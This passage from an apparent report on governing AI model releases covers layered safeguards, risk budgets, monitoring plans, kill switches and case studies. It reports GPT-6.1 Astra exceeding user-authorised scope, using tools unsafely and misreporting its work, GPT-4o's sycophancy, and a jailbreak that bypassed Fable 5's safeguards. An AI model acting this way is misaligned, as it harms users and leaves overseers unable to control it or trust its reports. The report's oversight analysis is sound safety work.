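| Does it weaken an existing defense? | Does it remove a difference that kept the layers from failing together? | Removal of the old classifier, if it had different training data |

The developer has to repeat the tests and update the record after every change, including changes by its suppliers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which studies the use of AI models to write, defend and test software, recommends measuring dependence again whenever a model is updated. Yang's experience shows why the record should name the exact version of each model. For one judge, an older model than the one Yang had requested answered 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was the model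 name recorded with each call. A developer that rents its monitor from another company could similarly fail to notice a model change that removes the independence it had measured.

### Choosing a remedy

Building the layers on **different base models** helps to some extent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which voting among three AI-written programs reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues found that the choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. But coming from different companies is weak evidence that models are independent. Where Yang had reliable records of which model had answered, judges from different companies were about as closely linked as judges from the same one. A second supplier also costs money and may mean sending users' conversations to another company.

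How a developer combines the models also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. For safeguards, blocking a request if any layer flags it can catch more harmful requests than a majority vote, but it also causes more false alarms.

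**Different signals** are better supported by the evidence, since Yang's fixed rules and judges overlapped so little. For an AI service, a developer could combine a classifier that reads messages with monitoring of account behavior over time and limits on what the model can access. Fixed rules also need little compute. But a different kind of layer still has to be effective. Yang's rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud computing, which they hadn't been written to cover. Adding rules for that area cut their overall miss rate by a fifth, but any three of the judges together already stopped every additional action the rules caught.

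Using separate teams protects against shared failures less than one might expect, because people who work separately can still make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. Separate teams can keep one person's configuration error from reaching every layer, but they will share any omission in the policy they all follow. A developer that pays for a second team should have it draw up its own list of dangerous requests before seeing the first team's list.

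The main drawbacks of **updating layers at different times** are delay and extra testing of the intermediate versions. None of these studies tested it, so the case for it rests on engineering judgment. If the developer added B's new classifier to version A first, it could measure how the classifier's misses overlap with those of A's refusals, which it already understands. However, if the new classifier and B's refusals were trained on the same data, releasing them a month apart would not remove that connection.

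## Making the decision to release, restrict or refuse

The reviewer found that version B's estimated increment of 0.0006 severe events a year falls in the middle illustrative band, so a manager who looked only at the estimate would approve it. But the reviewer also found that B fails to refuse too many harmful attempts, and that nobody has shown that its layers fail independently.

### Combining the evidence

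The simplest safe rule is to require a pass on every check, as the NRC does with its five principles. Reviewers can then reject a change because of its risk estimate alone, but can't approve it on that basis. A points system would work less well because it would in effect count the classifiers twice. B could earn points for its estimate and lose some for its weak refusals, but its estimate looks good only because the classifiers make up for those refusals.

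Safety margins also need to be considered together. With the other figures unchanged, B stays in the middle band until its refusals miss about 31% of harmful attempts, or until its classifiers miss 2.5%. Suppose the true rates are 28% and 2.3%. Each is within its own margin, but the total risk is then:

200 × 0.28 × 0.023 × 0.20 × 0.008 ≈ 0.0021

The increment is about 0.0011, which is in the highest band. A reviewer should therefore test bad values of several factors at once, as well as one at a time.

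Experts supply figures for the risk estimate and notice problems that no test covers. These problems don't appear in any calculation, so the reviewer has to record them separately and someone has to answer each one.

### How Waymo approves a software release

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has published a working process with several acceptance criteria. The company applies it to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025). Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out its twelve criteria:

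1. System safety: staff have analyzed the hazards and dealt with those above a set level.
2. Cybersecurity: staff have assessed how an attacker could get in and what would follow.
3. Verification: the system meets its written requirements, and staff have assessed the risk of any that it hasn't yet passed.
4. Collision avoidance: in conflicts that other road users start, the software does well enough against a reference model of driving behavior.
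5. Collision risk: predicted crashes per million miles, sorted by severity, compare acceptably with a benchmark for human drivers.
6. Impeded progress: the car doesn't stop, slow down or strand itself too often.
7. Traffic rules: the car obeys them often enough.
8. Vulnerable road users: the car behaves acceptably near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.
9. High severity: tests cover the foreseeable situations that could cause serious injuries.
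10. Conservative severity: staff have judged each reported bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause.
11. Risk management: staff have reviewed and approved each risk that remains above "very low", and are meeting the deadlines for resolving them.
12. Field safety: staff watch the cars in service and can suspend them.

For the ninth criterion, Waymo also considers how often its staff still discover new kinds of dangerous situations. Frequent discoveries suggest that many others remain unknown. An AI developer could track how many new attack methods its testers find each week, and hold back a version while that number stays high.

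Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation. A named owner for each method reports on the new release, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets. A team that doesn't run the tests writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

None of Waymo's criteria formally outranks the others. Waymo combines them by judgment because, according to Favarò and colleagues, it isn't currently possible to add up every source of risk in one figure. A single failing indicator seldom decides whether a release goes ahead, although single events have blocked whole releases.

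The board decides whether and how to release the software. It can start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage, allow more miles in some cities than in others, or exclude conditions such as dense fog. A mileage cap limits the expected number of crashes even if the software is worse than predicted.

Waymo sets its own numerical targets, and the guidelines don't include them, so outsiders can't tell how strict they are. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and regulation, argues that regulators should define acceptable risk and involve the public in doing so. The state does control some of the conditions under which Waymo operates. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a wider range of driving conditions in November 2025, and that Waymo then asked a second state agency to approve its updated passenger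 safety plan.

An AI developer has less reason than Waymo to trust an overall judgment across all the criteria. Waymo's cars drive enough miles for the company to check its predictions against crash data, while a developer could misjudge the risk of severe events for years without finding out. The developer should therefore keep firm pass marks for its risk estimate and its safeguard layers, but it could still copy Waymo's practice of setting targets in advance, naming owners and limiting exposure.

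### The possible decisions and their records

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that government reviews of AI models end in one of a fixed set of decisions, each with written reasons tied to published standards. Companies could do the same. A fixed set makes it harder to leave a risky change in an informal trial that nobody has approved.

| Decision | When it fits | What its record must specify |
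|---|---|---|
| Release | The change passes every check with room to spare | The results that would lead the developer to withdraw it |
| Staged release | The change passes, but common faults may appear only in real use | The size and length of each stage, and the results that would stop it |
| Restricted access | The risk is acceptable for vetted users or a small share of traffic, but not for everyone | Who gets access, and what evidence would justify widening it |
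| Added safeguards | The change fails because of a weakness that the developer can repair | The weakness, the repair and the tests that the repaired version must pass |
| Refusal | The change fails with no practical repair, or crucial evidence is missing | The failed check, and any evidence that would reopen the case |

A developer can combine several of these measures. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity also required stronger safeguards. Before the release, the company planned to have government agencies and independent organizations evaluate the model's hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

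Whatever the decision, the record should identify the exact versions of the weights, system prompt, tools and safeguards. It should give the risk estimate with its range, the assumptions that could reverse the decision, the result of every check on a safeguard layer, and any objections with the answers to them. It should also name the person who decided and set an expiry date for the decision, because attackers will keep learning after the tests end.

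Someone also has to decide what happens if a review runs out of time. De Mooy wants government reviews to end in release by default, since an agency could otherwise delay a model indefinitely. When a developer reviews its own update, withholding the update by default is better, because users still have the old version and a team that could gain approval by waiting would have little reason to supply evidence.

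### The decision on version B

A manager should be able to read the decision on one page, with the evidence in separate documents. The page for B could look like the example below. All figures and the testers' objection are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Replace version A with version B, which has new weights, weaker refusals and a new classifier. Account monitoring, tools and access stay the same. |
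| Estimated risk | 0.001 severe events a year under A and 0.0016 under B. The increment of 0.0006 is in the middle band, and the total is below 0.01. |
| Assumption that could reverse the result | The layers fail independently. B leaves the middle band if about 0.7% of the attempts that defeat the refusals also defeat the classifiers for the same reason under both versions, or about 0.5% if this happens only under B. |
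| Layer checks | Failed. The refusals miss 25% of harmful attempts (limit 15%). With the classifiers gone, the yearly risk is 0.08 (limit 0.037). |
| Margin | Small. B reaches the top of the band if its classifiers miss 2.5% instead of 2%. |
| Objections | Two testers think B gives in sooner during long conversations. Nobody has tested this. |
| Decision | Do not release B. Keep A in service. |
| Conditions for a new review | Show with 95% confidence that the classifiers miss under 2.5% of the attempts that get past B's refusals. Measure how account monitoring performs on the attempts that the classifiers miss, and recalculate the increment. Bring B within both layer limits. Test long conversations. |
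| Decided by | A named manager who is not on B's team |
| Expiry | 90 days, or any change to B |

B passes the incremental risk test only if its layers fail independently, so its release has to wait for evidence that they do. OpenAI made a similar decision about training in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

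Gathering the evidence for B would take many test attempts. If the classifiers' true miss rate is 2%, testers need about 5,600 attempts that get past the refusals to show that the rate is under 2.5%. B refuses three quarters of harmful attempts, so they would have to make about 22,400 in total.

It would be cheaper to repair the refusals first. If B missed only 10% of harmful attempts, as A does, its classifiers could miss up to 6.25% of the rest before the total risk reached 0.002 and the increment 0.001:

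200 × 0.10 × 0.0625 × 0.20 × 0.008 = 0.002

Showing that the miss rate is under 6.25% takes only about 150 attempts that get past the refusals, or about 1,500 attempts in all. The repair would also bring B within both layer limits. Retraining makes B a new version, so the developer would have to repeat its other tests, but the repair would probably still save time.

Alternatively, the developer could ask to offer B only to vetted customers, who account for a tenth of serious attempts. Suppose 10% of the attempts that defeat the refusals also defeat the classifiers for the same reason. Restricting B this way would cut the increment from about 0.0065 to about 0.00065 if both versions had this weakness, and from about 0.0084 to about 0.00084 if only B had it. Both lower figures are in the middle band. B's refusals would still break the limit for that layer, so the reviewer would have to justify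 an exception in writing. The developer would also need good evidence that its vetting keeps attackers out.

### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, the results of its prepared tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But its release process had no test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for some other kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

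Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call." ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

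The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because its main evidence was users' approval, and people often like a model that agrees with them. A larger trial would have had the same flaw and only made OpenAI more confident.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to make several changes:

- Problems of behavior, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even if the only evidence is indirect or consists of testers' impressions.
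- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing gets more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to users who volunteer to try them and give feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

A developer can't let every doubtful tester veto an update, because testers are sometimes wrong and some updates fix safety problems. It could instead let an objection delay the release for a fixed time, such as a week, while someone designs a test that could confirm the concern. For GPT-4o, testers could have stated 100 false beliefs to both versions and counted how often each agreed. If nobody can design a suitable test, whoever approves the release should record why they overruled the tester.

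### GPT-6.1 Astra and the unpublished standard

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model's alignment tests. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had missed its standards for staying within the scope of what users had authorized and for telling them accurately what work it had done.

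Press accounts based on the Wall Street Journal's report give more detail. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, and it used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor.

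It was also less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. A model that works around every obstacle will sometimes work around one that its user wanted to keep. OpenAI did not let the improvement in persistence offset the failures, which is the correct way to apply a rule that requires a pass on every check.

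However, neither OpenAI's statement nor the press accounts gave a test score or a limit. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model narrowly missed the standard or failed badly, or whether OpenAI will hold later models to the same standard. The decision is still some evidence that the standard constrains OpenAI, because the company gave up a planned commercial release. OpenAI could have published a little more without helping attackers, for instance that the model exceeded its instructions in 3% of test runs, compared with 2% for its predecessor and a limit of 1% (all invented figures).

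OpenAI's written rules have been similarly imprecise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, objects that it was unclear how much assurance would be enough for a model at the High level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company announced another rewrite in August 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* explained that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. The company doesn't appear to have published the new version by late November.

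In late September OpenAI also published guidelines for training models more safely. The Indian Express reported that these cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training, but not the release of a model. OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" that it was working towards, so it still had no public standard for its release decisions.

### Who approves and who checks

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company's leaders accept or reject recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The committee can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

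In November 2026 OpenAI also gave four outside organizations access to its internal work. ITPro reported that OpenAI linked the access to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement under which the company had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. Among them, METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train.

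The fourth, Apollo Research, will have six people working at OpenAI for four months, as thezvi describes. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

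In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators access like that of employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators' tasks were narrow and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to staff. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

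Slack matters because informal doubts often appear there first. The GPT-4o testers' unease would have been easy to miss in a folder of test results. The first assessments concern training and internal use, so they may not cover a public update such as B. The evaluators' announced role is to investigate and report, while managers at OpenAI still decide what to release.

Governments have various powers to check these decisions:

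| Government | What it can do | Does a model need its approval before release? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Require developers to publish safety information, and sue them | No |
| EU | Demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce serious risks, and impose fines | No |
| US federal government, under Executive Order 14409 | Examine a model for up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees | No |

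California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that under SB 53, California trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have much of the technical expertise, but gives public bodies ways to verify their claims. As passed in 2025, SB 53 required large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but did not require an independent audit. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

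The state can also sue. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can expose bad decisions and discourage further ones, but only after the release or incident.

In the EU, the AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. Under the AI Act it can ask for documents, test a model, order a developer to comply, and restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that follows the Code of Practice sends the office its reasons for accepting the risk, but doesn't have to wait for an answer.

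In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which instructed a group led by the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, to design a process for examining models before release. As De Mooy explains, participation is voluntary because an executive order can't create new legal duties for companies by itself. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret. De Mooy reports that nobody had defined when the 30-day period begins, what justifies an extension or what happens when the period ends.

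### Approval by the developer or by a regulator

Developers can approve a change faster than a government reviewer can. If OpenAI made five major updates in a year and each spent 30 days with a government reviewer, the reviews would take up to 150 days. Some delay is worthwhile, but the reviews would also delay changes that repair safeguards. But developers may move too fast. The Decoder mentions reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, said that automation had helped it find "a good balance."

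Developers usually know more about their own models than outsiders do, but outsiders can find what developers missed. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), US government testers found two security flaws in a product that OpenAI had already released. The testers at first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws, but then found a way. The arrangement was voluntary, which shows that a government can contribute expertise without the power to approve releases.

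Neither arrangement guarantees openness. A company can withhold its test results as commercially confidential, and a government can classify both the results and the standards. De Mooy accepts that some technical findings must remain secret but wants the government to publish the categories of capability that trigger a review, how long reviews last and how they end. She notes that roughly 100 organizations had received access to restricted models without any published criteria for choosing them. A company also has little basis for appealing a secret decision.

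The strongest argument for outside approval is the developer's conflict of interest. A developer earns money from a release, while the public bears most of the harm if it goes badly. The developer can also change its own rules. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements when a rival is less careful. A regulator has other biases and may be too cautious, because people will blame it more readily for an accident than for delaying a useful product, or too lenient, if its government wants national companies to win.

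The best compromise is probably to divide the decisions by risk, as the NRC does. Developers could approve changes in the lowest band themselves and send a regulator the records. For changes in the middle band, an independent assessor would have to confirm the evidence the decision depends on. The regulator would decide on changes in the highest band and on any that break a limit for a safeguard layer. It would also need to check a random sample of the developers' own approvals, because a developer could otherwise avoid scrutiny by underestimating the risk.

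Under this arrangement, a regulator would have to decide on B because its refusals break a limit. If the developer fixed the refusals and B still fell in the middle band, an assessor would instead check the tests of whether the layers fail independently. If the fix lowered B's estimated risk below A's, as the illustrative figures suggest, the developer could approve B on its own. But that estimate would also assume that the layers fail independently, so the assessor should still check the evidence for this before B reaches users.

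## Monitoring a released change and withdrawing it

Suppose the developer retrains version B until its refusals miss only 10% of harmful attempts. B then passes its new review, and the developer releases it to everyone. B's illustrative risk is now 0.00064 severe events a year, compared with 0.001 for version A.

Any of the five factors in that estimate could already be wrong, or could become wrong as attackers learn. The developer has to monitor the model after release to test these factors against what happens, and to detect a decline early enough to act before anyone is harmed. Monitoring also provides figures for the next review, because B's risk is now the base risk for the next change.

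### What the reactor guide expects

When approval of a reactor change depends on monitoring, the NRC wants its staff to be confident that the operator measures things that reflect the risk and has set reasonable limits. The operator should also be able to notice a decline long before the public is in danger.

The NRC worries most about changes that affect many components at once. If an operator tests a whole class of valves less often, for example, they might all deteriorate in the same unexpected way. Operators should therefore compare how equipment performs over time with the assumptions in their analysis, watching the most important equipment most closely. When something fails, they should find and correct the cause and check whether similar equipment could fail for the same reason. They don't have to send the results to the NRC but should keep them on site for inspectors.

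Emergency equipment rarely has to work in a real emergency, so the NRC accepts the closest available evidence. For a backup generator, that might include its occasional real starts and tests under similar conditions. Operators can also measure battery voltages and watch how staff perform in drills.

An AI developer has the same difficulty. Only about 20 serious attempts a year would get past the repaired B's refusals, and its classifiers would miss one of those every two and a half years. If the classifiers got worse, the developer would need years to notice from real use, so it has to keep attacking its own product after release.

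### A monitoring plan for version B

The plan should fix each threshold and the response to it before release. All the figures below are illustrative.

| Quantity | Assumed at approval | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | About 17 a month | 30 in a month | Look for the cause, such as a jailbreak circulating online, and recalculate the risk |
| Miss rate of refusals | 10% | 15% | Return users to the previous version until the refusals work again |
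| Miss rate of classifiers | 2% | 4% | Run the old classifier alongside the new one and begin a full review |
| Miss rate of account monitoring | 20% | 30% | Limit what new accounts can do and repair the monitoring |
| Time from an alert to suspending the account | 4 hours | 12 hours | Suspend flagged accounts automatically until staff catch up |
| Traffic that skips a layer | None | Any | Close that route the same day |
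| Repeatable methods that beat every layer | None known | One | Withdraw B, or block all requests on the affected subject |

A threshold has to be far enough from the expected value that chance seldom triggers it. If serious attempts still arrive at 200 a year, a month with 30 or more will occur about once in 40 years. But the developer counts only the attempts it identifies, so better detection can also raise the number.

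Suppose testers make about 5,000 attempts a week, and 500 get past the refusals. If the classifiers have a miss rate of 2%, they should miss about 10 of those 500. They would reach a threshold of 20 misses by chance about once in six years. If their miss rate had doubled to 4%, they would have about an even chance of reaching it each week, so the developer would probably know within two weeks. Testers need to use new attack methods every week, because otherwise the classifiers could keep passing after real attackers had switched to other methods. The developer can test account monitoring by having staff pose as attackers using ordinary accounts.

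Several small declines can add up to a large one. Suppose attempts rise to 300 a year and the miss rates rise to 14%, 3% and 25%. None of these crosses its threshold, but the risk is about four times what the reviewer approved:

300 × 0.14 × 0.03 × 0.25 × 0.008 ≈ 0.0025

The developer should therefore also recalculate the total every month. A sensible limit is 0.002, because B would then have added 0.001 to A's original risk and reached the top of the middle band.

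### Keeping a running total

A cumulative budget works only if someone keeps an accurate record of how much of it each change has used. The NRC would ideally like an operator's risk model to include every earlier change. For approved changes that aren't yet in the model, the operator should report the estimated increase in risk, the equipment affected, any qualitative arguments for the change, the compensating measures it promised, and the results of monitoring. Operators may also list earlier changes that reduced risk.

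An AI developer's record could look like this:

| Event | Effect on yearly risk | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Last full review of version A | – | 0.001 |
| The repaired B replaces A | −0.00036 | 0.00064 |
| Tests show that B's classifiers now miss 3% | +0.00032 | 0.00096 |
| The developer gives B a new tool | +0.0005 | 0.00146 |

The third event isn't a change by the developer, so a record of only approved changes would omit it and show a total of 0.00114. The record also needs to link each estimate to the promises it depends on. If the reviewer approved the tool because staff would check how new accounts used it, and a manager later ends those checks to save money, the estimate of 0.0005 no longer holds, and without that link nobody can notice.

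### Safety cases with live indicators

In 2024, researchers proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, which use live measurements to flag claims that need another look. A running total doesn't show which claims in the safety case have stopped being true. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the 2024 proposal and adds reusable patterns for arguing that a system is still safe after an update.

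The idea draws on work in other industries. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to use safety performance indicators, which are measurements chosen to show when a safety claim may be false (*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, 2024). *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how to attach these indicators to a safety case's claims and assumptions, the evidence for them, and the barriers that prevent harm.

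For B, one claim might be that the classifiers miss under 4% of the attempts that reach them, with the weekly attack test as its indicator. If the test found a miss rate of 5%, the software would flag that claim and every claim that depends on it, including the claim that B's total risk is below 0.002. A person would then decide whether to repair the classifiers, restrict B or withdraw it.

The safety case also needs to state where it applies. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends tying it to a model version, a setting and a level of capability, and listing the events that require a reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability, wider use or new information about attackers. DeepMind had argued that its models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against their developer's wishes. The reviewers objected that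 DeepMind had described the models and the tests but not the deployed system the argument was supposed to cover. Without that description, it is hard to tell when a change has made the argument out of date.

Live indicators can't warn of a failure that nobody thought to measure, and a broken indicator can look like an improvement. If the logs stop arriving, the recorded count of harmful attempts falls to zero. The software should therefore flag a claim when its data are missing as well as when they are bad. Companies that build on another developer's model should also treat the model's exact version as an indicator, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the supplier may update it without notice.

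### Going back to an earlier version

To withdraw B quickly, the developer needs a complete copy of the previous system, including its prompt, tools and safeguards, and enough computers to run it for every user. It should also practice the switch. OpenAI took about 24 hours to return everyone to the earlier GPT-4o, which would be slow in a security emergency. Suppose attackers found a method that beat all of B's layers, and all 200 serious attempts a year used it. The risk would then be 200 × 0.008 = 1.6 severe events a year, so each day of delay would add about 0.0044 expected events. That daily addition is nearly seven times B's risk for a normal year, and a widely shared method would probably attract more attackers. The approval record should therefore state how long a withdrawal may take.

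The earlier version isn't always the safest fallback. Version A's risk is 0.001, which is higher than the repaired B's when B is working normally, and attackers have had longer to study A. Adding B's new classifier to A would make a better fallback, with a risk of 0.0004, unless that classifier is what failed. The developer should keep testing its fallback against new attacks, since an unmaintained system may be unsafe by the time it's needed.

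A developer can often withdraw part of a change, for instance by switching off a tool. Anthropic built partial withdrawal into Claude Fable 5. When the model's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In an emergency, a developer with such a system could send requests on more subjects to the older model without shutting off the new one.

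Withdrawing a new version becomes harder the longer people have used it. Businesses build products around its abilities, and security teams may use it to repair software. OpenAI has said it will slow or stop the deployment of systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard, but such a promise will be harder to keep once millions of people rely on the system. Developers can reduce the disruption by telling customers which version would be restored and letting them test their products on it in advance.

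A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights. It can stop offering the file, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, share it and retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer's classifiers and account monitoring don't protect those copies, so it also loses most of its ability to detect misuse. A review of a plan to publish weights should therefore assume that the safeguards will fail and that the release is permanent. The developer could first offer the model through its own service, where it can still correct mistakes, but a good record there wouldn't show what people would do with an unprotected copy.

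### How Control Room stops a research job

OpenAI has published a maximum stop time of 35 seconds for its research systems. Under Control Room, each research job in which a model works as an agent must have an approved safety case, and every job must have an identification number. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the software running the model checks that this number is still valid each time the job requests output. A monitoring system or a researcher can stop the job by cancelling its number. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI hopes to reduce the delay to zero.

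Control Room covers research, such as training and testing, but not the public service. According to Raj, OpenAI has separate systems for taking down models offered to customers, so the 35-second figure doesn't show how fast OpenAI could withdraw an update to ChatGPT. Control Room also stops only the model's output. The research program using the model may continue to run, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, so anything the model has already started might continue too.

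The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide. OpenAI was slow to stop a training run in September. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped," according to a company statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, ITHome reported. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room and no figures on how often the company has used it.

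### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it three days later because of a US government order. On the day of the release, it also gave a small group of security partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. A program that paid outsiders to attack Fable 5 had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, in more than 1,000 hours. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

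Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and Anthropic received an order to stop giving foreign nationals, including those it employed, access to either model. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export license. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq. It couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.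 Its other models stayed available.

The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the license terms, and to alter the list of organizations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the length of the standoff at two weeks, while *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) puts it at about three. By Anthropic's dates, the public was without Fable 5 for 19 days.

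Before the return, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which by the company's account blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic made further commitments:

- It will give the government early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
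- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research and testing.
- A new team will watch the main channels for reporting jailbreaks at all hours.

Anthropic did not say which of these commitments, if any, the government had made a condition of the model's return.

### Whether an estimate or a limit guided the decision

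No published risk estimate or limit appears to have guided either the suspension or the return. In his letter, Lutnick warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). He didn't explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Members of Congress asked for the factual basis and the technical evaluation in a June 18 letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, testified that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

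There is still a reasonable case for acting quickly. Testers had found the bypass within days of the model's release, and Anthropic said the unprotected version was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nobody could know at first whether the same method would unlock more dangerous abilities. Waiting risked a cyberattack, which the government couldn't reverse as it could a suspension. The government may also have had intelligence that it couldn't publish, and it had reason not to rely entirely on a company that was losing money while its model was offline.

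Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers almost nothing new. Every other model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic argued that if every frontier developer had to recall models over such findings, new releases would essentially halt. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The suspension also affected users. Mondaq reports that Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its loss of access.

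Anthropic's comparison with other models is relevant evidence about incremental risk. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and success on easy flaws doesn't show what the technique could do with hard ones. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and is weak evidence about the next one. Anthropic also reported that testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, considered both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong." If that is accurate, weakness in the old safeguards doesn't explain the 19-day suspension well, and the public record contains no better explanation.

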